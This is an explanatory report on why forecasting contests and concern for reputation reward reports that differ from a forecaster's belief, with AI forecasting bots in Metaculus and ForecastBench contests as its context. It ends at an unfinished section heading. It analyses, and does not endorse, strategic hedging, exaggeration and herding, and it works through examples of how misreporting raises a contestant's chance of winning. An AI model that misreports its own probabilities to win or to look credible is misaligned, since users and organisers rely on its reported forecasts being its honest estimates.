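# Strategic hedging and herding when AI systems compete as forecasters

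## How probability forecasts are scored and where AI systems compete

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Software agents built on large language models now produce such forecasts in large numbers, and the organisers of tournaments and leaderboards rank the agents against one another and against people. This competition can lead forecasters to publish probabilities that differ from their actual estimates. They may hedge strategically, shading a forecast toward their rivals' forecasts to protect a lead, or herd, moving closer to the consensus than the evidence warrants. Economists and statisticians have long studied both behaviours in human forecasters, but AI systems have only recently become serious competitors.

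In this report, an AI system's "belief" is the probability that its model and research support before any adjustment for rivals or an audience, including any adjustment the developer's instructions call for.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. Let o stand for the outcome: 1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between report and outcome, and lower is better:

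Brier score = (r − o)²

A report of 70% therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Ahead of time the forecaster can work out only an expected score, which weights the two results by their probabilities:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the report. The other term, (r − p)², is the squared distance between report and belief, and it is zero only when r equals p. For a belief of 70%, the expected score is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², so the forecaster does best by reporting 70%.

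The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln r if the event happens, ln(1 − r) if it does not. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Its expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which also peaks at r = p. Both formulas, applied to a belief of 70%, give these values:

| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
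|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −∞ |

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. Some plausible formulas lack this property. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability assigned to the correct outcome. A forecaster asked whether a fair die will land on six believes the chance is about 17%. Under that rule, reporting this belief earns 0.72 on average and reporting 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence.

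The Brier and log scores differ most near 0 and 1. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score can fall without limit. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus limits such losses by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

Tournaments also need to allow for the fact that some questions are harder than others. Metaculus does this with the peer score, which is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the others on the same question, times 100:

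Peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

If three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +37.9, −5.3 and −32.6. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so one forecaster's score can rise only if others' scores fall. The peer score is still proper. The formula subtracts an average that a forecaster's own report doesn't affect, so the report that maximises the expected log score also maximises the expected peer score.

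### Accuracy, rank and reputation

All of this holds for a forecaster who wants the best expected score, but one who wants to finish first may need a different report. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance, and one reports 70% while the other reports 90%. The second has the worse expected Brier score, 0.25 against 0.21. But if the event happens, the second scores 0.01 and the first 0.09, so the second wins on this single question seven times in ten. Over several hundred independent questions of the same kind, the honest forecaster would almost certainly have the better total score. Over a handful of questions, or in a field so large that someone is bound to be lucky, the best expected score is a much weaker guarantee of first place.

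Concern for reputation can also lead forecasters to report probabilities they do not believe. Clients and employers often judge a forecaster long before the outcomes are known, and they may do so by how sensible a forecast looks next to everyone else's. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because the reward comes from their opinion rather than the score.

These motives can produce several distortions. Exaggeration means reporting a probability further from the crowd's, or nearer to 0 or 1, than the forecaster believes. Strategic hedging means reporting a probability closer to the rivals' than the forecaster believes, which suits a leader because leader and pursuers then gain and lose together. Herding means moving a report closer to the consensus than the evidence warrants, which deprives readers of the forecaster's private information. Some papers use "extremizing" to mean exaggeration,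 but the term is better kept for aggregators' practice of pushing an average of several forecasts further from 50%.

Similar patterns can appear in the data when no forecaster is responding to rivals or an audience. Underconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 50% for reasons unrelated to rivals. On a question where the crowd is also near 50%, an underconfident bot is hard to tell from a hedging one, so a cautious probability is poor evidence of strategy. Copying means submitting a visible crowd forecast or market price, or a number very close to it. Shared error is the tendency of forecasters to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction, whether or not they influence each other. Two bots that run on the same language model and read the same news service may agree closely even if neither has seen the other's forecast, so agreement alone is poor evidence of herding.

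### The main venues

Metaculus runs its AI contests under the name FutureEval. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a leaderboard, on which major models answer most open questions from a fixed prompt, and tournaments for bots built by outside developers. The tournaments pay out $175,000 a year. The main one offers $50,000 and repeats every four months, and a small one called MiniBench runs every two weeks. Professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answer some of the questions each season for comparison with the AI systems.

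In the spring 2026 tournament, a new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes, and Metaculus scored the forecast in place at closing. It ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores and awards prizes in proportion to the square of that sum. The professionals had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so copying them cannot explain the bots' results, but the forecasts within each group were not necessarily independent of one another.

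People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. Metaculus provided $5,000 for the edition that runs from late August 2026 to January 1, 2027.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models about events that have not yet happened. Lightning Rod, a company that sells AI forecasting, points out that this leaves a model with no answer to memorise or look up. The institute compares the models with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and so already have a market price. Foresight Arena is another contest, built for AI agents.

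Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket accept orders from both people and programs. A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens, and traders read its price as a rough probability. Traders do not have to state their own probability estimates. A bot that estimates the chance at 70% expects to profit, fees aside, from buying at any price below 70 cents. How far it moves the price depends on its capital, its risk tolerance and its estimate, so the market price does not show any one trader's forecast.

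### How AI systems compare with people

FutureEval has the longest series of direct comparisons between bots and professional forecasters. For each season, Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another, using each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. To get the head-to-head score on a question, the bot team's probability for the actual outcome is divided by the professionals' probability for it, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

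| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no significant difference (p = 0.935) |

The score for the second quarter of 2025, converted back from logarithms, means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. The professionals scored better on 64% of the shared questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were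 by larger margins.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap in the next season, 0.26 points per question. Neither result proves that bots and professionals forecast equally well. The spring interval is consistent with a modest lead for either side, and the change between the two seasons was not statistically significant. The comparison also overstates how well the typical bot did, because it uses only the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals never saw. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Individual rankings also favour professionals, though less than before. They would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring, and they took six in summer, including the first four.

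The Metaculus Cup has moved in the same direction. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cautions that a season of about fifty questions leaves a lot to luck. In late August, before the summer results were final, AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville, who works with Preseen (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). An AI system went on to win the summer edition, the first time one had won the cup, Hindustan Times reported in September (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

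ForecastBench results are more disputed. In July 2026 the benchmark's maker, the Forecasting Research Institute, concluded that AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* objects to the benchmark's design and adds that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. By November the blogger Scott Alexander considered the matter settled for conventional questions. His *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that specialised systems equal or beat the best people and that general-purpose models are about six months behind them. The FutureEval figures support the more limited claim that pooled forecasts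 from the best bots are now hard to distinguish from those of pooled professionals on questions that resolve within months.

When scores are this close, misreporting a few forecasts can change who wins. It could not have done so when the bot team trailed by 20 points a question, but it could have among the leading bots of spring 2026. Their average peer scores ran from 13.2 to 18.9, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus could not clearly separate any of the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, finished with 5,442 points, 149 more than Preseen-Atlas with 5,293. Raising a forecast from 90% to 95% adds 5.4 points when the event happens, so the runner-up could have closed the gap by doing this on 28 events that happened. But if the winner had reported 99% instead of 95% on a single event that then failed to happen, it would have lost 161 points and the title.

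Margins in the Metaculus Cup are smaller. On the August 20, 2026 leaderboard, which de Neufville reproduced, the bot laertes led benshindel, the highest-ranked human, by about 40 points. A forecaster could gain that much on a single question by holding 90% instead of 60% from the day it opened, if the event happened.

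## Why a contest with one winner rewards inaccurate reports

In a winner-take-all contest, the report most likely to finish first can differ from the one with the best expected score. It can be further from the rivals' reports or closer to them, depending mostly on what the rivals report and whether the forecaster expects to be ahead.

### One event and two contestants

On a single yes-or-no event, the contestant whose report is closer to the outcome wins. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters who believe the chance is 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 90%, the first forecaster would instead win if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance. Going from 80% to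 91% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.11², or about 0.012, and adds 60 percentage points to their chance of winning.

Most forecasters care about their score as well as their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two people who report on one event and value both a proper score and a bonus for doing better than the other. It finds that each should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe. In the example above, a bonus worth just over 0.02 Brier points would be enough to justify the move to 91%.

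That example assumes that the forecaster knows the rival's report, but exaggeration can pay without this knowledge. Suppose the forecaster thinks the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome. A forecaster with belief p who reports r then wins with probability pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). If winning carries a bonus worth b Brier points, the best report balances the bonus against the penalty (r − p)²:

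Best report = p + b(2p − 1)/2, capped at 0 and 1

With a bonus of 0.2, a forecaster who believes 60% should report 62%, one who believes 70% should report 74%, and one who believes 90% should report 98%. One who believes 50% should still report 50%. Someone who cares only about winning should report 0% or 100%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that readers who take such reports at face value will think the forecasters are overconfident, even if the forecasters' beliefs are well calibrated (events they believe have a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time). A reader who knows how strongly each forecaster wants to win can undo the exaggeration, but that is hard to know in practice.

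The rival may be strategic too. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a contest between two players who care only about winning, one of whom knows more than the other. The event's true chance is equally likely to be p or 1 − p, where p is below one half. Only the informed player learns which it is, so the uninformed player believes the chance is 50%.

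In equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed player reports 0. The uninformed player tosses a coin and reports either 0 or 1. Half the time both report 0 and tie. The other half, the informed player wins if the event fails to happen:

Informed player's chance of winning = ½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − p) = 3/4 − p/2

The uninformed player wins with the remaining probability, 1/4 + p/2, which is 40% when p = 30%. If both players had reported honestly, at 30% and 50%, the uninformed player would have won with probability 30%, so that player gains from the guessing.

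The informed player cannot restore the old odds by staying at 30%. A guess of 0 or 1 is closer than 30% whenever the guess is right, and a coin toss is right half the time, so an honest 30% would win only half the time against it. In a longer version of the paper, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) also check the uninformed player's alternatives. Any report strictly between 0 and 1 would win only when the event happens, which is 30% of the time here, compared with 40% from guessing.

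### Crowded fields

With many contestants, a forecaster also has to consider how many others would share a win. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, studied this problem for forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth. Everyone starts from the same public estimate, and each forecaster receives a private signal. The forecaster closest to the truth takes the prize. As the number of forecasters grows without limit, the expected payoff from a forecast c becomes a ratio:

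Payoff from c = (likelihood that the true value is c) ÷ (density of rival forecasts at c when c is true)

An honest forecast is a weighted average of the public estimate and the private signal, and it maximises the numerator of the ratio. A small move away from the honest forecast therefore barely lowers the numerator. The denominator falls steadily as the forecast moves away from the public estimate, because honest rivals cluster around that estimate. So the forecaster gains by moving slightly further from the public estimate than the honest forecast, and honesty is not an equilibrium.

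Let a be the precision of the private signal divided by the precision of the public estimate, where precision is one over the variance. Then:

Honest weight on the private signal = a/(1 + a)

Equilibrium weight in the contest = (√(a² + 4a) − a)/2

The table applies these formulas to a public estimate of 2% growth and a private signal of 4%.

| Precision of private signal | Honest weight | Contest weight | Honest forecast | Contest forecast |
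|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the public estimate's | 0.20 | 0.39 | 2.40% | 2.78% |
| Equal to it | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3.00% | 3.24% |
| Four times as high | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.60% | 3.66% |

The least informed forecasters exaggerate most, because they have little private information and an honest report would leave them close to the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the resulting forecasts excessively differentiated. A reader who knew how precise each forecaster's private information was could still recover that information from the forecasts.

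Financial analysts' earnings forecasts give the model some support. An honest forecast should not help predict its own error, whereas an exaggerated one tends to be too high when it is above the consensus and too low when it is below. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite several studies that found this pattern. Other economists have questioned its statistical significance because analysts often miss in the same direction. Some kinds of concern for reputation would also produce the pattern.

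Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that this incentive can push probability forecasts to the extremes. In their model, all contestants have the same information and know it. With enough contestants, everyone in equilibrium reports either 0 or 1 on every event, and the share of contestants who report each combination of outcomes approaches that combination's true probability. If 100 contestants face one event with a 70% chance, about 70 report 100% and about 30 report 0%. Each then has a 1% chance of winning. A contestant who honestly reported 70% would lose whatever happened, because someone else would always be closer.

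When a contest has only one winner, that winner is simply lucky, but the full result applies only if the field is very large. Twenty yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes, so a few hundred entrants cannot cover them all in proportion to how likely each one is.

### More events do not guarantee honesty

Many organisers assume that with enough questions luck evens out, so that honest reporting, which maximises a forecaster's expected score, also gives the best chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues call this belief folklore and quote a line from Aldous (2019), *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*: "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". Aldous is describing only the expected score, for which the statement is correct, and he later notes that someone who only wants to win should not report truthfully.

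Monroe and colleagues argue geometrically that a contest with one winner rewards inaccurate reports. A forecaster's reports on two events are the coordinates of a point in a square, and the actual outcomes are one of the square's corners. With more events, the square becomes a cube or hypercube. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the point to the corner, so the contestant with the nearest report wins. With two contestants, the boundary between the corners each one wins runs halfway between their reports. A contestant who moves their report closer to the rival's, without matching it, also moves the boundary toward the rival.

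Suppose a contest has 20 independent events and a forecaster correctly believes that each has a 30% chance. The only rival reports 50% throughout. The lower total Brier score wins, and the contestants split a tie. The rival's total is 20 × 0.25 = 5 whatever happens. If k events happen, a forecaster who reports r on every event has a total of 20r² + k(1 − 2r). For any r below 50%, that total beats 5 when:

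k/20 < (r + 0.5)/2

The forecaster wins if the share of events that happen is below the midpoint between the two reports. With honest reports, the midpoint is 40%, or 8 events. The chance that 7 or fewer happen is 77.2%, and the chance of exactly 8, a tie, is 11.4%. Counting half of the ties as wins, the forecaster's chance of winning is 83%. Reporting 40% instead moves the midpoint to 45%, or 9 events, and raises that chance to 92%.

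| Report on every event | Expected Brier score per event | Forecaster wins outright if | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 6 or fewer events happen | 69% |
| 30% (honest) | 0.21 | 7 or fewer happen | 83% |
| 40% | 0.22 | 8 or fewer happen | 92% |
| 45% | 0.2325 | 9 or fewer happen | 95% |
| 50% | 0.25 | never, as every result is a tie | 50% |

Reports of 20% and 40% lower the expected score by the same amount, but the 20% report (exaggeration) lowers the chance of winning by 14 percentage points, while the 40% report (strategic hedging) raises it by 9. The difference comes from variance. An honest forecaster expects to beat the rival by 0.8 points over the whole contest, with a standard deviation of 0.82. A forecaster who reports 40% expects a smaller lead of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation halves to 0.41. An upset is less likely because the expected lead is now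 about 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a basketball team that runs down the clock when it is ahead. A team that is behind attempts more three-point shots, and a weaker forecaster has a similar reason to exaggerate.

Their theorem covers contests of this kind with any number of weaker rivals. One forecaster knows whether each event's probability is p or 1 − p. The others know nothing and believe every event has a 50% chance. If there are enough events and everyone reports approximately honestly, the informed forecaster can improve its chance of winning by instead reporting the midpoint between its belief and 50%. These hedged reports win for every combination of outcomes in which the near-honest reports would have won, and for some others. For a belief of 10%, the midpoint is 30%. In a large enough contest, reporting it gives the forecaster a better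 chance of winning than any set of reports whose typical distance from the belief is 4 percentage points or less.

Therefore, no equilibrium exists in which everyone is approximately honest, however many events the organiser adds. So far, the players' equilibrium strategies are known only in the smallest cases. Even with two events and two players, the equilibrium mixes hedging and exaggeration. If both events have a 40% chance, the informed player reports 50% for both events with probability 37.5%. Otherwise, that player picks one event at random, reports 0% for it, and reports 50% for the other.

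Adding events reduces the gain from hedging. In a version of the worked example with 100 events, honest reports win about 98.3% of the time and reports of 40% win about 99.9%. Hedging is still the better strategy, but a forecaster who ignored it would rarely lose a prize as a result. The example also requires a forecaster who is well ahead of everyone and knows it. Monroe and colleagues think this is rare in real contests, where several good forecasters usually compete at the top.

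### When two contestants stay roughly honest

Monroe and colleagues also prove a result in favour of honesty, for a forecaster who has settled every report but one. The other events will leave some gap between the two contestants' totals, and the last event can change that gap by at most one Brier point in either direction. If the forecaster thinks the contest is close and the gap could take a wide range of values, each small improvement in the last event's score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. Maximising that chance is then almost the same as maximising the expected score, which the forecaster does by reporting honestly.

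The theorem requires the gap to have a standard deviation of at least 4 Brier points, whatever the forecaster reports. The forecaster must also think the contest is reasonably even, with a chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. A further technical condition is that the forecaster's beliefs about the score differences are smooth. Under these conditions, the largest misreport on any event shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many events.

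These conditions exclude a rival whose reports are known, because the forecaster could match them and make the gap zero. The 20-event example therefore falls outside the theorem, even with thousands of events added. The conditions are also hard to satisfy together. More events widen the range of possible gaps, as the theorem requires, but they also make a contestant who is even slightly better almost certain to win. The theorem therefore fits two closely matched forecasters who cannot predict each other's reports.

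The proof covers only two contestants, but Monroe and colleagues conjecture that in a larger field, a good forecaster among many good ones also has a reason to exaggerate. A forecaster there has to beat the best of the others, and the best of many scores is usually well above the average even when everyone is equally skilled. This puts the good forecaster in much the same position as a weak one facing a single strong rival. Monroe and colleagues also suggest that a contest with enough events may still pick the best forecaster even if nobody reports honestly.

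### How often the best forecaster loses

A hundred questions may be far too few for that. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions in which nobody behaves strategically and contestants differ only in accuracy. The true probabilities range from 5% to 95%. A contestant with an error of 10 percentage points reports a probability 10 points too high or too low on each question, at random.

In head-to-head comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually wins. A contestant with an error of 5 points beats one with an error of 10 points 77% of the time, and a perfect forecaster beats the 10-point contestant 87% of the time. But when Aldous entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

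In the simplest case, every event has a 50% chance, and a perfect forecaster reports 50% on all 100 questions and scores exactly 25. Someone who randomly reports 40% or 60% on each question has a worse expected score of 26, but the standard deviation is about 1, so they beat the perfect forecaster roughly 15% of the time. Among 300 contestants, someone's errors will mostly be in the direction of the outcomes. Aldous estimates a winning score of about 23.

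The perfect forecaster in that field has no chance of winning with honest reports. Deliberately moving each report about 14 points, up or down at random, would give that forecaster roughly a 1 in 400 chance of scoring 23 or better. That is close to the 1 in 300 chance each person would have if the winner were drawn at random, so even perfect knowledge of the probabilities gives almost no advantage in this contest.

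Aldous's result depends on how accurate the best contestants are. When he made everyone less accurate, with errors from 5 to 35 points or more, better forecasters became more likely to win than worse ones, though less reliably than one might expect. He considers the model's more serious weakness to be its assumption that contestants err independently. Real forecasters share errors, so a real contest has fewer lucky outliers than his simulation.

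Entries from a real contest support a milder version of the same conclusion. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs an annual contest in which entrants give a probability for every possible game in the US college basketball tournament. Lopez and Matthews won the first edition, which used a version of the log score. In *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014), they simulated the tournament many times using the 433 submitted entries to see how much of their success was luck. If one of their two entries had contained the exact probability of every game, they would have been about 50 times as likely to win as a randomly chosen entrant, but that entry would have had at most about an even chance of finishing in the top ten.

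### What contestants have done

Entrants in the Kaggle basketball contest noticed early that accuracy might not be enough. In slides for a talk, Arfa (2015), who had finished 79th of 341 teams that year, listed gambling more as one of the lessons he had learned and suggested adjusting the predictions for a few games by hand. He added that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this. The remark about the bottom teams matters because published accounts of strategy usually come from winners.

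The best-documented case is that of Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, who won a college basketball forecasting contest in 2017. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* says he had more than 440 competitors. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what the other entrants were likely to submit. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times to find the entry that most often finished in the top five, which earned a prize. He estimated that submitting his model's probabilities unchanged would have given him a 15% chance of a prize, and that the entry he chose raised it to 25%. Part of that gain came from a rule that allowed two entries. Witkowski and colleagues quote Landgraf's account as evidence that misreporting happens in practice. They add that it harms the organiser in two ways, because the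 published probabilities are not the entrant's best estimates and because the entrant puts effort into predicting rivals that could have gone into predicting games.

Some successful entrants reject such adjustments. LaRock (2026), in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, describes coming 21st of 3,485 in the 2026 edition, which used the Brier score. LaRock had been tempted to lower the probabilities of strong favourites to allow for upsets, but concluded that any manual change to the model's output is mathematically guaranteed to worsen the score. That is true of the expected score if the model's probabilities are correct. Cutting a favourite from 93% to 90% then worsens the score by 0.0009 on average, although it helps in the games that the favourite loses. But untouched probabilities do not necessarily give the best chance of first place among thousands of entries, as Landgraf's calculation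 shows.

The winner of a forecasting contest on world events admitted even more plainly that he had adjusted his forecasts to improve his chance of winning. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports on the contest, in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, modelled his chance of winning as the probability of being accurate divided by the density of competitors with similar predictions, which is almost exactly Ottaviani and Sørensen's payoff ratio. He thought other entrants were underrating the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he reported higher probabilities than he otherwise would have, both for the invasion and for its likely effects on inflation and asset prices. Because these forecasts would tend to be right or wrong together, raising them widened the range of his possible scores much more than the same changes on unrelated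 questions would have. He expected to do much worse than the average entrant if Russia did not invade, but he accepted that risk because he considered last place no worse than second.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, wrote on his entry that he was being deliberately overconfident and that this slightly lowered his expected score. According to the entry form, contestants could gain no strategic advantage from dishonest predictions, and he pointed out that this was false. He also said that he would have given his true probabilities if the organiser had asked for honesty, but the organiser had promised the winner eternal glory.

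## Why concern for reputation pulls forecasts toward the consensus

Most professional forecasters depend on what clients and employers think of them, rather than competing for a single prize. This often gives them a reason to move their forecasts toward the consensus, whereas a crowded winner-take-all contest rewards moving away from it.

### How an audience judges ability

In the paper that presents their contest model, Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyse a forecaster who wants to seem well informed. They call this reputational cheap talk, because the forecast affects the forecaster only through how the audience interprets it.

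The forecaster and the audience start from the same public estimate of some quantity. The forecaster then receives a private signal and publishes a forecast. More able forecasters tend to receive signals closer to the truth, but neither side knows how able the forecaster is. When the true value comes out, the audience infers the signal from the forecast, and thinks better of the forecaster if the signal was close to the truth. The audience judges the signal rather than the forecast alone because anyone can keep their errors fairly small by repeating the public estimate.

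Suppose the public estimate of an economic index is 50, a forecaster's signal is 60, and the two are equally precise. The honest forecast is halfway between them, at 55. An audience that assumes this forecast is honest will infer a signal of 60. But the forecaster expects the index to be 55, so a signal of 60 will probably look about 5 points too high. The forecaster therefore publishes 52.5, so that the audience will infer a signal of 55.

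More generally, if an honest forecast puts weight w on the private signal:

Honest forecast = public estimate + w × (signal − public estimate)

Shaded forecast = public estimate + w² × (signal − public estimate)

A well-informed forecaster with w = 0.8 cuts its forecast's distance from the public estimate by a fifth, and a poorly informed one with w = 0.2 cuts it by four fifths. The least informed forecasters shade their forecasts by the largest proportion, just as they exaggerate the most in a contest. The incentive to shade disappears if the signal is perfect or if there is no public estimate to move toward. It also disappears if the audience commits in advance to grading the forecast by the size of its own error, because 55 is then the best report.

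### When the audience expects shading

An audience that knows about this incentive can try to undo the shading. If it expects a forecaster with a signal of 60 to publish 52.5, it will infer 60 from 52.5. But the forecaster still wants the audience to infer 55, so it would now have to publish 51.25. The forecaster has the same incentive to shade further under any reporting rule that lets the audience recover the exact signal, so no such rule can be an equilibrium.

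In equilibrium, forecasters reveal only part of what they know. Ottaviani and Sørensen's simplest informative example has two messages, "high" for any signal above the public estimate and "low" for any signal below it. If the public estimate and the signal in the index example both have a standard deviation of 10 points, "high" amounts to a forecast of 55.6 and "low" to 44.4. Forecasters with signals of 51 and 80 would both send "high".

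These forecasts are unbiased, because the index averages 55.6 after a "high" message. But they are less precise, with an expected squared error of about 68, compared with 50 for honest forecasts and 100 for the public estimate alone. Bias can return if forecasters care about accuracy as well as reputation, or if the audience is not fully rational, and both seem likely in practice.

When forecasting a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who cares about reputation can still be honest if the public estimate is not too close to 0% or 100%. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study a forecaster who receives a yes-or-no signal and reports it, truthfully or not, to an audience. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time on average. If the public estimate is 60%, a "no" signal lowers the forecaster's belief to 39%, so the forecaster honestly says "no" because that is more likely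 to look right. If the public estimate is 80%, the same signal lowers the belief only to 63%, so the forecaster says "yes" and the audience never learns of the contrary evidence. In this example, honest reporting is possible only when the public estimate is between 30% and 70%.

All this assumes that forecasters know no more about their own ability than the audience does. More able forecasters have better signals and so move further from the public estimate. A forecaster who knows their own ability may therefore exaggerate their distance from that estimate to look more able.

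### Being wrong alone

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents an earlier model, in which the harm a mistake does to a manager's reputation depends on whether others made it too. Managers make investment decisions one after another. "Smart" managers receive informative signals and "dumb" ones receive noise, but nobody knows which managers are which. Smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because the same evidence can mislead all of them. A manager who is wrong alone therefore looks dumb, whereas two who make the same mistake may both be smart but unlucky. This gives the second manager a reason to imitate the first and ignore a contrary signal.

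Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required these correlated errors. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it generally does not. Suppose each manager's signal is right 70% of the time on average, and the investment has an even chance of paying off. The first manager invests, which reveals a good signal and raises the chance to 70%. If the second manager then gets a bad signal, the chance falls back to exactly 50%. Investing and not investing would be equally good for that manager's reputation, and only the fear of being wrong alone leads the manager to invest.

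But if the chance starts at 60%, it rises to 78% after the first manager invests and falls only back to 60% after the second manager's bad signal. Investing is still more likely to look right, so the second manager follows even if their errors are independent. Correlated errors strengthen the motive to follow, but a forecaster can have a reason to move toward a published consensus even when no other forecaster would share the blame.

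### A laboratory test

Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know what a forecaster privately believed. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem with an experiment using balls that had a coloured shell and a coloured core. A reporter saw whether the shell was blue or orange and reported a colour to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from an informative urn, in which shell and core always matched. In the other urn, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was more accurate.

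The 94 participants played 64 rounds. In half of them, 60% of the cores were blue, and in the other half 80% were. Reporters had to report a blue shell truthfully but could call an orange shell blue. The experimenters also ran sessions with computerised evaluators that treated every report as truthful. The table gives the results for experienced participants.

| | 60% blue cores | 80% blue cores |
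|---|---|---|
| Chance that the core is blue after an orange shell | 33% | 57% |
| Equilibrium prediction | Honesty possible | Misreporting only |
| Honest plans, human evaluators | 49% | 37% |
| Honest plans, trusting computers | 66% | 34% |
| Average rating after a wrong "blue" report | 35% | 30% |
| Rating justified by reporters' actual behaviour | 40% | 44% |

As the theory predicts, reporters were less honest when the public information favoured blue more strongly. Given how the human evaluators behaved, misreporting raised a reporter's expected rating by about 10 points with 80% blue cores. With 60% blue cores, it lowered the expected rating by about 2 points, yet about half of reporters' plans still involved misreporting. Reporters also differed widely from one another. About 41% mostly misreported in both conditions, and 30% were mostly honest in both, perhaps because they disliked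 lying. Only 15% switched between conditions as the theory predicts.

The evaluators' behavior was more surprising. When reporters often say "blue" whatever they see, a wrong "blue" report reveals little about the urn, so evaluators should punish it less, but they punished it more. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty. Where the incentive to misreport was strongest, this harshness reduced the profit from misreporting but did not eliminate it.

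Computer evaluators programmed to trust reporters made them more honest only when 60% of the cores were blue, because only then was honesty the best response to those evaluators. When the computers instead learned from experience how far to trust reporters, reporters behaved no differently than with human evaluators. The experiment is good evidence that concern for reputation can suppress a minority signal. But its reporters chose between two colours and never saw a rival's report, so it did not measure how far a forecaster would move a probability toward the crowd's.

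### Analysts and economic forecasters

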